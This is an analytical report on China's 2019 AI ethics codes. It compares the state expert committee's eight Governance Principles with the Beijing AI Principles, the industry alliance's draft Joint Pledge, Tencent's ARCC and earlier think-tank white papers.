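# China's 2019 AI ethics codes: the state expert committee's principles compared with industry, academic and standards-body texts

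## The bodies that wrote the codes, and the first texts of 2017 and 2018

China's 2019 AI ethics codes are a group of short, non-binding texts on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The most official is the Governance Principles, eight principles for "responsible AI" that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published on 17 June 2019. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by MOST and the city government, released the fifteen Beijing AI Principles. On 31 May the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued a draft self-discipline pledge for companies, the Joint Pledge. The internet company Tencent had its own four principles, known as ARCC, and a national committee for information security standards, TC260, completed a white paper on AI in the autumn. This report compares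 the ideas these texts share and the points on which the state committee's principles differ from the rest.

China had a deadline, which is probably the main reason its AI codes appeared so close together. Some of the Chinese activity was also part of a worldwide trend, as companies, professional associations and governments were publishing AI principles in those years. President Xi Jinping had also called in 2018 for laws, ethics and institutions to keep AI development "healthy".

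### What the State Council asked for in 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's chief administrative body, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Most of the plan is industrial policy. It aims for China's core AI industry to be worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. It also sets ethical and legal goals for the same dates, quoted here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". By 2025 it was to have an initial set of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, and be able to assess and control the security of AI systems. By 2030 the laws and norms were to be "more comprehensive".

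At the start of 2019, officials had less than two years to produce the first norms. They had great freedom over what to produce, because the ethics targets had no measure attached, unlike the industry targets, which were sums of money that could be checked. A single page of principles could count as "initial" norms in "some areas".

A later chapter of the plan is more specific. The State Council wanted research into civil and criminal liability for AI, a system for tracing decisions and holding people accountable for them, an ethical framework for humans and machines working together, and a code of conduct for the people who design AI products. It also wanted companies and the industry to practise "self-discipline", and tougher discipline for those who abuse data, violate privacy or act unethically. The codes of 2019 were a form of self-discipline, as the tougher discipline needed legislators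 and regulators.

In *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues describe the plan not as a central directive but as a "wish list" with strong incentives, from which companies and local governments could choose. They were discussing technology projects, but the description also fits the ethics codes. The State Council said what kind of text it wanted but did not give any one body the sole right to write it, and several bodies with overlapping membership then wrote their own.

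### Two ministries and their satellites

MOST is responsible for science policy and research funding, and the State Council put the office for implementing the 2017 plan inside it. In early 2019, MOST set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the Expert Committee), chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The Expert Committee wrote the Governance Principles.

The other ministry, Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), oversees manufacturing, electronics and telecommunications. MOST had the coordinating role, but Roberts and colleagues point out that MIIT issued the guidance for the plan's first stage. That guidance was a three-year action plan running to 2020, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) notes that it includes concrete metrics for measuring progress.

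Two think tanks under MIIT appear repeatedly in this report. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) works on technology policy. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) works on standards, the technical specifications that products must meet or that manufacturers agree to follow. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that CESI is also the ministry's Fourth Electronics Research Institute, so it has little independence from MIIT.

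TC260, the technical committee for information security (now cybersecurity) standards, sits under the Standardization Administration of China, outside both ministries, but its contributors are familiar. SESEC (2020), a European service that follows Chinese standardisation, counted 29 organisations that compiled TC260's 2019 white paper, including CESI, Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba.

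The AIIA was founded in October 2017, three months after the State Council's plan. Four central agencies led the founding: MOST, MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China. CAICT and CESI were among the founding institutions, and CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat. By December 2018 CAICT and the AIIA were publishing jointly, starting with *人工智能发展白皮书* (2018), a white paper on AI development.

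### Texts without penalties

Chinese ministries can make binding rules and punish companies that break them, but neither ministry used that power for the 2019 codes. A set of principles describes what developers should do. A pledge adds a promise by its signatories, but nobody inspects them or fines them for breaking it. A standards committee's white paper is a little closer to practice because its recommendations can later become standards.

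*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, found a large gap between principles of this kind and the standards, laws and company procedures that would put them into effect. Other countries have the same gap, but MERICS judged it especially wide in China, where the Communist Party treats AI as a means of state control and puts political security above individual rights.

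The codes still carry some weight, even without penalties. The government sponsors many Chinese AI companies and is often a major customer, so those companies have reason to care how officials see them. The same relationship can also work against the codes. MERICS pointed to companies that made ethical pledges while selling facial recognition and ethnic-minority analytics to the security services.

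### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" is protection against accidents and "security" is protection against attackers or enemies, so a translator has to choose between them each time the word appears. In DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan, AI should develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way in one passage and stay "secure and controllable" in another. CSET's table of contents for a CESI white paper lists a chapter on "safety, ethical, and privacy issues" and a later heading for "security/ethics standards". CSET's translation of the TC260 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition*, uses "security" in the title and "security and safety" in the summary.

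The stock phrase "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) has the same ambiguity. An engineer can read it as requiring software that does not fail and that an operator can switch off, while an official can read it as requiring that AI not disturb public order. Both readings are legitimate, and the writers will very often have meant both. MERICS took the Expert Committee's related term "societal security" to imply social stability on the Party's terms, with collective wellbeing ahead of individual freedom. The word "safe" in an English version of one of these codes may therefore have this wider meaning.

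### How much of an industry body is the AIIA?

The Joint Pledge is usually described as the industry's text, in contrast to the state committee's. Whether that is right depends on who belongs to the AIIA. For *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, CSET researchers Luong and Arnold (2021) took the member list on the alliance's website as of 26 March 2020 and looked up each entry in company websites, press coverage and commercial databases. The alliance reported 630 members, but the list had 567.

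They then sorted the entries by type. For-profit companies counted as industry, even when the state owned them, and universities counted as academia. Government covered public bodies at every level, state-affiliated think tanks and any alliance that government bodies had helped to set up. They counted 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government members, which makes the AIIA nine-tenths industry. The remaining four entries are three duplicate company listings and one member that fits no category.

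State ownership was coded separately. A company counted as state-owned if the central government's commission for state assets oversaw it, or if a business database showed state-affiliated shareholders. Even a small state holding could satisfy the second test. Fifty-seven companies qualified. Together with the 21 government members, they bring the state's share of the whole list to 78, or about one in seven.

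State-owned companies and government members have their largest share in the top tier of the AIIA's three tiers. Together they hold nearly half of the 28 vice-chair positions, but make up 19 percent of the 189 board members and 9 percent of the 350 ordinary members. The vice-chairs include China Mobile, the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE and the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation.

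Luong and Arnold concluded that the alliance's activities can reasonably be assumed to reflect central government priorities, possibly more than the industry's own where the two diverge. They inferred this from who holds the seats, without records of votes or drafting sessions. As supporting evidence, they note that the alliance argued that authoritative third-party platforms, including itself, should lead the standardisation of AI chips, in preference to standards developed by private companies. The alliance also steers funding to companies. The start-up iDeepWise won its medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. The researchers estimate that 311 of the 511 companies have fewer than 50 employees. Such sums can be decisive for a firm of that size, so it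 seems unlikely to dispute the wording of an ethics pledge.

The AIIA's founding agencies, secretariat and vice-chairs all tie it to the state, though this evidence has limits. State-owned companies have commercial interests and, as Luong and Arnold acknowledge, do not follow every order from above. The membership list dates from ten months after the draft pledge and cannot show who wrote the pledge. Even so, while companies would have to follow an AIIA text, "industry" is a poor description of where it came from. A disagreement between the Joint Pledge and the Governance Principles is therefore weak evidence of a disagreement between business and the state. It may just as well reflect the different habits of MIIT's think tank and MOST's committee.

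### CESI's white paper of January 2018

CESI, a standards institute, was the first of the Chinese bodies to set out ethical principles for AI after the 2017 plan. It published its white paper on AI standardisation in January 2018, under the guidance of the Standardization Administration. The title pages of the Chinese original, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), list 30 compiling organisations, including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM and Intel. CESI's texts are therefore less purely governmental than their label suggests, just as the AIIA's are less purely industrial.

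About three of the more than fifty pages in CESI's document cover safety, ethics and privacy. CESI mainly wanted China to help write AI standards early, while other countries were also only starting. Those three pages, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) covers, set out principles on which CESI thought society could agree.

The principle of **human interest** is that AI should ultimately serve human welfare. CESI explained this as respecting human rights, bringing the greatest benefit to people and the natural environment, and reducing risk to society. Its example is a university that uses machine learning to assess applicants and trains the system on its past admissions. If earlier admissions staff discriminated against women, the system will learn the pattern, and each new round of decisions can reinforce it, even if nobody intends this.

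The principle of **liability** has a technical and a commercial side. People should be able to hold a developer or department responsible for the technology, and a compensation system should exist for when an application causes harm. CESI tied this to transparency, because it is hard to decide who should pay for the consequences of a neural network's output without knowing how and why the network produced it.

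**Consistency of rights and responsibilities** is often listed as a third consideration, as MERICS does, but the text puts it under liability, as the rule for companies that use AI commercially. These companies should keep proper records of business data and accept supervision of their algorithms and reasonable review of their products. In return, they may protect their core parameters as trade secrets. CESI was trying to settle a conflict between secrecy and oversight, since a company can invoke secrecy against almost any request to explain a decision, but it did not say how far that secrecy should extend. It conceded that the industry had the balance wrong and that engineers and design teams tended to ignore ethical questions.

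The privacy pages are surprisingly pointed for a ministry's think tank. CESI argued that a user's consent is no longer enough, because software can deduce things the user never agreed to reveal, including facts about friends and colleagues. It also warned that government departments and their staff could cause harm by misusing citizens' data.

### CAICT's white paper of September 2018

CAICT approached the subject through *anquan* (safety or security). Its AI security white paper, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) dates to September 2018, begins by defining the field. According to the full definition in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), AI security covers the reduction of risks from immature technology and malicious use, the use of AI for cybersecurity and public safety, and a management system to keep AI's overall development steady.

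CAICT divided the risks in cyberspace into four types. Cybersecurity risks include flaws and backdoors in networks and in the software frameworks for machine learning. Data security risks include leaks, tampering and biased training data. Algorithmic risks come from defective models and from "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow. Information security risks concern the content that AI helps to spread, and CAICT's examples include software that synthesises content, which can make online scams more convincing. Beyond cyberspace, CAICT added risks to society, including mass unemployment, and risks to national security, by which it meant the military and the political system.

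Bias in training data is an ethical problem in CESI's paper and a security problem in CAICT's, although both institutes belong to the same ministry. The term *anquan* is broad enough to include bias. It also covers online censorship and the monitoring of public opinion, which CAICT lists among useful "security applications". CAICT therefore treats surveillance as a remedy, whereas some people think AI ethics should protect against it. "Secure and controllable" has another meaning in the recommendations, where CAICT applies it to sensors, chips and basic algorithms that China should be able to make itself, so that foreign suppliers could not cut it off.

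CAICT also urged a personal information protection act that would draw on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and clearer legal duties for those who design, make, sell and use AI products. It proposed that universities, research institutes and companies draw up ethical norms under government guidance, to bind system designers and developers and to set limits on the aims of research. It called for stronger self-discipline among companies, especially the large internet platforms that hold huge amounts of personal data. Eight months later, the alliance whose secretariat CAICT runs released the draft of the Joint Pledge.

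## Codes from Tencent, the Beijing academy and the industry alliance

Tencent's four AI principles began as four questions that its chairman and chief executive, Pony Ma, asked near the end of a speech on AI in Shanghai in September 2018. Tencent is one of China's largest internet companies, and its messaging service, WeChat, had reached a billion monthly users by then.

### From four questions to ARCC

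Most of what Ma told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 September concerned business, such as Tencent's medical imaging software and its plans for Shanghai. He then turned to the harm AI could do. Criminals in China, he said, were already using it to hide the spread of computer viruses and to make online fraud more precise. The Chinese text of Ma's speech ends with four questions for AI practitioners around the world, each built on one word:

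- *Kezhi* (knowable): can algorithms become clear, transparent and explainable?
- *Kekong* (controllable): how can people keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and must a specific person still answer for what an AI system decides?
- *Keyong* (available): can as many people as possible use AI and share its benefits, so that no technology gap opens up?
- *Kekao* (reliable): can AI repair its own vulnerabilities fast enough to be safe, stable and dependable?

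Ma made no promises on Tencent's behalf. Zhang (2018), in *Business leaders have their say on AI*, reported the questions in English with "known" as the first word. Jason Si, dean of the Tencent Research Institute, produced the English version that lasted. He chose "comprehensible" instead and changed the order so that the initials spelled ARCC, pronounced "ark". He explained that Noah's Ark had preserved human civilisation and that AI needed its own "ethical ark". According to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), Si gave a speech on Tencent's approach at a Peking–Stanford conference on internet law on 3 December 2018.

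### What the four words require

An outline from Tencent Research Institute gives Si's elaboration in short phrases. The World Economic Forum published a more readable version in May 2019 as the essay *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, which TechNode (2019) also ran. Si addresses AI developers and companies in general, and mentions Tencent mainly as the maker of the products he uses as examples.

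**Available** means that AI should reach as many people as possible, including old and disabled people and those in poorer regions. Si also included fairness under this principle. Developers should check that their data are accurate, up to date, complete, relevant and representative, and should look for and remove bias while building a system, which he called "ethics by design". He also listed safeguards that companies or regulators might use, including impact assessments, algorithm audits and an ethics board. Si pointed out that Google and Microsoft already had internal ethics boards. Tencent apparently did not, since *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, an international survey from July 2019, found no sign of one.

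**Reliable** covers testing, protection against cyberattacks and privacy. Si's example is Tencent's self-driving car, which drove more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before the company got a licence to test it on public roads in Shenzhen. AI should also ensure "digital, physical and political security", terms Si did not define. "Political security" could mean the stability of China's political system, which CAICT had counted as part of national security. But Si's essay moves straight from the phrase to companies that train AI on personal data without consent, so he may have meant something milder. By April 2020 the institute had replaced "political" with "social" in its slides, without giving a reason.

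**Comprehensible** is the most developed of the four. Si proposed "differential transparency", in which companies disclose different things to different audiences. A regulator may need deep technical knowledge of a system, while a user needs a plain explanation of a decision and some account of the system's purpose, limits and effects. How much a company discloses should also depend on its intellectual property and the audience's technical literacy. This is a sensible way to handle software that even its developers cannot fully understand, but it also gives companies a ready reason to withhold information, and Si did not say who should settle disputes over disclosure.

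The same heading contains the strongest rights in ARCC. People should be able to challenge decisions that an AI system makes or helps to make, and victims of harm from AI should get relief. If an algorithm rejected someone's loan application, that person could presumably contest the rejection under this principle. Si did not say who would hear the challenge or pay for the relief, so a lawmaker or a company would still have to create these rights.

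**Controllable** means that humans stay in charge, that a system's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and that someone defines the boundary of what AI may be used for. Si did not say where that boundary should lie. He also applied the precautionary principle (acting against a serious danger before there is proof of it) to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have abilities as broad as a person's, and to artificial superintelligence, which would exceed them. In his view, both should serve humanity's interests if they ever appear. He was more relaxed in the essay, where he argued that worries about human extinction should not stop people from pursuing new technology.

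Si did not think ethics would be enough, though he was an executive at a company that binding rules would cover. He proposed a "spectrum of rules" that begins with social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation, where he placed ARCC. Binding standards and regulations come next, followed by criminal law for people who use AI maliciously. International law comes last, and his example is the campaign for a United Nations convention on lethal autonomous weapons.

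TechNode called Si's speech the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles to come out of China, but found it too short on detail to convince a reasonable sceptic.

### Tencent's 2019 report on technology ethics

In 2019 the institute and Tencent's AI laboratory went further in a report on technology ethics in the "intelligent era" and on rebuilding trust in digital society. Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a set of slides with almost the same theme, probably reflects the report's argument. The slides set out three layers, and ARCC is only the first, called "tech trust". The second, "individual happiness", concerns people's digital wellbeing and personal development. The third is the sustainability of society, which includes Tencent's slogan "tech for good". The Chinese news site Huanqiu (2019) reported that Ma said on 6 May 2019 he hoped this slogan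 would become the company's vision and mission.

The two added layers fill a gap in ARCC, which describes properties of a technology rather than its effects on users' wellbeing. A video app could be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable and still take up far too much of a teenager's day. Wellbeing is the harder subject for a company that earns money from games and social media, and the slides cover it in a few phrases.

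The slides also revise ARCC. They add that humans take responsibility for AI, which answers the question Ma had asked in Shanghai. The revised text on transparency gives companies more protection. It adds privacy and the safety of the application to intellectual property as considerations, and an explanation need not include the complete algorithm.

### Who wrote and endorsed the Beijing AI Principles

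BAAI was founded in November 2018 and released its principles six months later. Besides MOST and the city, its backers included universities and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii and Xiaomi, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, ran BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety and led the drafting. He knew the foreign literature well because he had started Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a project that collects such texts from around the world. He also sat on the Expert Committee, which published the Governance Principles three weeks after BAAI released its own.

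The Beijing principles came out on 25 May 2019, although TechNode and DigiChina both give 28 May. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gives the earlier date on its own page, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Stronger evidence comes from the state news agency Xinhua, which reported on 26 May, in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), that the release had happened on Saturday, the 25th. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools, also supports this date, since it puts the release three days after the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which came out on 22 May. The confusion may have come from later press coverage. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) has a dateline of 28 May, but the article gives the 25th as the release date.

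The endorsers were Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Automation and Computing Technology) and an industry league, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance. Despite the similar name, this league is not the AIIA. TechNode and others also list Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers, but Xinhua mentions them only as companies involved in the league. The league's signature is weaker evidence of a company's commitment than the company's own signature would be.

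### What the fifteen principles cover

Zeng's team sorted the principles by activity. Seven concern research and development, three concern use and five concern governance. Each is a heading with one to three sentences of explanation. The academy published them in English as well as Chinese, and Zeng told Xinhua that they showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society".

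Under the research principles, AI should serve humanity and respect "privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights". Developers should consider the ethical, legal and social risks of their products and take concrete action to reduce them. They should make systems as fair as possible, more transparent, more predictable and easier to audit. These systems should also work for people whom AI applications would otherwise neglect. The last research principle encourages open platforms, so that no company monopolises data.

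Users also have a duty to know enough about a system to operate it as its designers intended and to avoid misusing it. The principle on informed consent protects "stakeholders", a wider group than users, who should understand how a system affects their rights and interests and agree to it. When something unexpected happens, there should be a reasonable way to revoke data and services. For example, a patient who had shared scans with a diagnostic system might be able to withdraw them if the operator began using them for something else. The principle does not specify what counts as unexpected, or whether revocation means deleting the data or only ceasing to use them. Deletion would be much harder after a developer has trained a model on the data.

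The Beijing AI Principles recommend caution in promoting AI applications that could have a huge impact on jobs. This caution applies before jobs are lost, and it could in principle slow down a profitable product. The principles also encourage exploring new kinds of work that draw on human strengths, and a separate principle covers education and training to help people adapt psychologically, emotionally and technically.

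The principle of "harmony and cooperation" calls for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and countries to "avoid malicious AI race". It does not define a malicious race. Ordinary commercial competition is presumably acceptable, and the worry is more likely that rivals would neglect safety to win. The same principle recommends a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" for dealing with the effects of AI. Xinhua quotes Zeng using a version of this phrase for relations between organisations, institutions and countries, though it could also refer to humans living alongside machines.

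The final principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence, along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. TechNode cited this as one reason the Beijing text had more substance than the OECD's. It still called the principles "yet another list of feel-good sentiments", because they lacked technical detail on how to build systems that follow them. The drafters had partly anticipated this objection, as one governance principle calls for more specific guidelines for particular fields. Another calls for regular revision, with rules that match the state of the technology and do not hinder its proper use.

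TechNode's other objection is harder to answer. Its writer believed the drafters were sincere but found the text hard to take seriously while the Chinese state was using AI for mass surveillance of particular ethnic groups. The principles apply to AI use in general, with no exception for the police. MERICS later made a similar objection to China's codes in general.

### The Joint Pledge, article by article

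The AIIA released its draft six days after the Beijing text and invited comments from members and the public until 30 June. The draft has 18 articles in four chapters and is more like a contract than a list of values. Companies, universities, research institutes and industry organisations that research, design, make, operate or service AI would promise, as "we", to honour the articles. DigiChina translated all 18.

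The general aims in Chapter I (Articles 1 to 4) are that AI should respect human freedom and dignity, improve people's lives, be fair and avoid harm to society. Under Article 1, AI must not weaken or replace humanity's position, and under Article 3 it should not leave disadvantaged people worse off.

Chapter II (Articles 5 to 9) is the most technical. Article 5 covers systems that are "secure/safe and controllable", DigiChina's translation of *anquan kekong*. Signatories would assess risks throughout a system's life, make the system harder to tamper with, and ensure that humans can supervise it and promptly take over. An engineer could test the takeover requirement, for example by measuring how long an operator needs to regain control of a vehicle.

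Article 6 may be the most demanding. Signatories would have to be able to describe, monitor and reproduce a system's decision-making process, and make its results explainable, predictable, traceable and verifiable. To reproduce a decision, a company would have to keep careful records of at least the input and the exact version of the model that processed it. Those records would not necessarily let it explain the decision, because a company can rerun a neural network and get the same answer without learning why the network gave it. The article's reference to continuous improvement in transparency softens the duty a little.

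Under Article 7, signatories would collect personal information only when lawful, legitimate and necessary, and would give extra privacy protection to minors. Article 8 would make rights and duties clear at each stage from research to operation, so that people can quickly identify who is responsible when something goes wrong. It also encourages companies to develop, within existing law, new kinds of insurance that spread the social risks of AI.

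Article 9 bars algorithms from discriminating by race, gender, nationality, age, religious belief, "etc.", which leaves room for other grounds. Signatories would keep testing their algorithms for discrimination, and would seek more varied research staff and more comprehensive training data. But the ban protects "users". A person whom a surveillance camera misidentifies is not a user of the camera, and would have to rely on the more general promise of fairness in Article 3.

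Chapter III (Articles 10 to 14) covers what the signatories would do as organisations. Article 10 commits them to ethics review, in which a committee examines a project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. They would also "progressively" build up industry supervision, but the draft has no timetable and names no supervisor. Under Article 11, signatories would help write technical standards, make principles such as controllability, explainability and privacy more measurable, and develop the capacity to assess them. Article 11 may be more important than Article 10, because without a measure nobody can show that a company has broken a principle.

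Article 12 promotes open-source tools and shared data, and promises to "break data islands and platform monopolies". DigiChina noted that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were vice-chairs of the alliance, so some of the country's largest platforms would have been promising to act against their own market position. Article 13 promises public education about AI, ethics training for practitioners and digital retraining for workers whose jobs AI has replaced, but does not specify who would pay for the retraining. Article 14 adds a promise to continue research into risks.

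The supplementary provisions in Chapter IV (Articles 15 to 18) leave enforcement weak. Signatories would obey the law, which already bound them, and accept "society's supervision". The draft contains no complaints procedure and no penalty, not even expulsion from the alliance. Individual industries could write their own norms based on the pledge, and the AIIA kept the right to revise and interpret the text.

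The AIIA does not appear to have published a final version or a list of signatories, though it may have circulated one among its members. DigiChina wrote at the time that it was unclear whether all the members would sign. There is therefore no good evidence that Tencent, Baidu or any other member accepted these 18 articles. The alliance later got named companies to sign a different text, its AI Safety Commitments of December 2024.

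## The state committee's eight principles compared with the other codes

The Expert Committee was only a few months old when it published the Governance Principles on 17 June 2019. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates the committee to February 2019, while the committee's chairman, Xue Lan, gave March, according to DigiChina. The government office that promotes the 2017 plan set up the committee, and both dates may be right if the office approved it in February and the members started work in March.

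### Who sat on it

Liu called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government", which overstates what it was. It had seven members, and none of them was a serving official:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chairman)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer
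- Yin Qi, Megvii, a facial recognition company

Zeng had just led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and Megvii was one of BAAI's backers. A Megvii executive sat on the committee that told developers to eliminate discrimination, although MERICS names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities.

According to the committee's announcement, which accompanies the Chinese text, the drafting involved an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts and a request for opinions from many parties. The announcement does not name any respondents or list any resulting changes. DigiChina names one outsider, the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee, who reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

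### The eight principles

The whole document takes up about two pages. In summary, the committee asked for:

1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve humanity's common well-being, conform to human values and promote harmony between humans and machines. People should avoid misusing it, and abuse and malicious use should be prohibited.
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should protect the rights and interests of everyone with a stake in a system, and eliminate bias at each stage from data collection to the finished product.
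3. **Inclusion and sharing.** AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions, help disadvantaged groups adapt, and avoid data and platform monopolies.
4. **Respect for privacy.** Individuals have a right to know and a right to choose, and should have better ways to withdraw permission to use their data.
5. **Security/safety and controllability.** Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and "gradually" become open to audit, supervision and tracing.
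6. **Shared responsibility.** An accountability mechanism should make clear what developers, users and the people on the receiving end are each responsible for. People should hear about possible risks and effects.
7. **Open collaboration.** Disciplines and countries should work together towards an international framework for governing AI.
8. **Agile governance.** Officials and developers should find and resolve risks promptly while still promoting innovation, and keep studying the risks of more advanced AI.

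Some of the third principle's breadth probably comes from official vocabulary. The committee wrote of "green", "coordinated", "inclusive" and "shared" development. All but "inclusive" are among the five development concepts that the Communist Party adopted in 2015. The other two concepts, openness and innovation, appear in the seventh and eighth principles.

English readers have mostly read the principles in either DigiChina's translation or the version that China Daily published and the Chinese Academy of Sciences reposted. Both have "respecting human rights" in the first principle, but the Chinese phrase is *renlei quanyi*, the "rights and interests" of human beings, rather than *renquan*, the normal term for human rights. *Quanyi* is a milder, more everyday word that also appears in the name of China's consumer protection law.

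The China Daily version differs from the Chinese in other places too. It ties the principles to the United Nations' sustainable development goals, while the Chinese mentions only sustainable development. It adds "as much as possible" to the call to eliminate bias. It also changes "societal security" to "social security", which an English reader could easily take to mean pensions.

### The four texts side by side

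The table uses the Chinese text of the Governance Principles, DigiChina's translation of the Joint Pledge, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's English text of the Beijing principles, and Tencent Research Institute's outline of ARCC. Numbers in brackets refer to principles or articles. The Beijing principles are not numbered, so the table gives their headings.

| | Governance Principles | Joint Pledge | Beijing AI Principles | ARCC |
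|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | Common well-being of humanity (1) | Well-being and livelihood (Art. 2) | Benefit to all mankind (Do Good) | Human development and well-being (Available) |
| Rights language | Human "rights and interests", beside societal security (1) | Freedom and dignity (Art. 1) | Privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, rights (For Humanity) | Dignity, rights and freedoms (Available) |
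| Fairness | Eliminate bias; equal opportunity (2) | Keep testing for discrimination (Arts. 3, 9) | "As fair as possible" (Be Ethical) | Identify and eliminate bias (Available) |
| Privacy | Right to know and choose; withdrawal of permission (4) | Lawful and necessary collection; care for minors (Art. 7) | Respect for privacy (For Humanity); revocation (Informed-consent) | Privacy by design (Reliable) |
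| Control | Controllability and supervision (5) | Supervision and prompt human takeover (Art. 5) | Controllability (Control Risks) | Effective control by humans (Controllable) |
| Transparency | Improve transparency and explainability (5) | Describe, monitor and reproduce decisions (Art. 6) | Improve transparency and explainability (Be Ethical) | Different disclosure for different audiences (Comprehensible) |
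| Accountability | Accountability mechanism (6) | Promptly identify who is responsible (Art. 8) | More "accountable" systems (Be Ethical) | Challenges to decisions; relief for victims (Comprehensible) |
| Monopoly | Avoid data and platform monopolies (3) | Break platform monopolies (Art. 12) | Avoid data and platform monopolies (Open and Share) | Not mentioned |
| Jobs | Not mentioned | Retraining (Art. 13) | Caution where the impact is huge (Optimizing Employment) | Not mentioned |
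| Environment | Green development; saving resources (3) | Not mentioned | Benefit to nature (Do Good) | Not mentioned |
| International cooperation | Yes, respecting each country's principles and practices (7) | Cross-border exchange (Art. 9); international standards (Art. 11) | Global governance; no "malicious AI race" (Harmony and Cooperation) | Not mentioned |
| Advanced AI | "More advanced AI" (8) | Not mentioned; research on risks in general (Art. 14) | AGI and superintelligence (Long-term Planning) | AGI and superintelligence (Controllable) |
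| Enforcement | Accountability mechanism, no penalties (6) | Ethics review and industry supervision, no penalties (Art. 10) | Calls for implementation, no penalties (Subdivision and Implementation) | Audits and an ethics board as options, no penalties (Available) |

The first seven rows are the shared core, which is close to what people were writing elsewhere. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) reports that BAAI researchers ran a topic analysis on more than 20 well-known proposals for AI ethics and found five recurring themes: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. All four Chinese texts cover the five, though ARCC covers accountability only briefly, since the outline promises relief to victims without saying who owes it.

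Codes can easily agree on a principle as general as fairness. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers define fairness in several ways, some of which are incompatible. Group fairness would require a lending algorithm to approve applicants from two groups at the same rate, while individual fairness would require it to treat two people with similar finances alike. If the groups differ in average income, a bank may have to choose between the two definitions, and none of the four texts offers guidance on how to choose.

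### Which differences hold up

The committee is the only one of the four bodies that mentions neither dignity nor freedom, and it makes "societal security" a premise of AI development alongside human rights and interests. For personal data, however, it gives individuals a right to know, a right to choose and a way to withdraw permission. The Joint Pledge has "freedom and dignity" in its first article but no right of withdrawal in its article on privacy.

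The committee's omission of jobs, human takeover and ethics review is less revealing than it looks. ARCC also leaves out jobs, and the committee's line about helping disadvantaged groups adapt could cover some retraining. Only the Joint Pledge includes a duty to let humans take over a system. The academy asked for controllability in general terms, much as the committee did, and Tencent asked for "effective control by humans". The AIIA promised ethics review, Tencent listed an ethics board among possible remedies for bias, and the academy left ethics review out. These are mostly ways in which the Joint Pledge is unusual. The state also addressed human control and ethics review later: CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) lists human control among the subjects of later state norms, and rules that China released in trial form in April 2026 deal with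 ethics review.

All the texts except ARCC favour **international cooperation**, but only the committee added that an international framework must fully respect each country's own principles and practices. This may be only diplomatic courtesy, but it would also let a government answer foreign criticism of, say, its use of facial recognition by saying that other countries had agreed to respect its practices. MERICS notes that China still signed the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies, and that these drew on the OECD's principles.

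The codes differ on **advanced AI** mostly in vocabulary. The academy and Tencent named AGI and superintelligence, while the committee wrote of "more advanced AI" (*geng gaoji rengong zhineng*). Zeng worked on both the Beijing text and the committee's, so the committee almost certainly knew the other terms. Its phrase is vaguer but covers more, so researchers can study a system's risks without first deciding whether it counts as AGI. The committee and the academy both asked for continued research, and Tencent went a little further by invoking the precautionary principle.

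**Agile governance** is close to the academy's "Adaptation and Moderation". Both bodies wanted governance to keep pace with the technology without holding it back. In *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), committee member Li Renhan said that supervision should steer AI in the right direction and "leave room for exploration and growth". The academy explicitly called for revising principles, policies and regulations, while the committee wrote of better technical tools, management and governance systems and did not mention revising its own principles. The China Daily version adds that governance should be "adaptive and inclusive", which is not in the Chinese, so the two texts look more alike in English than they are.

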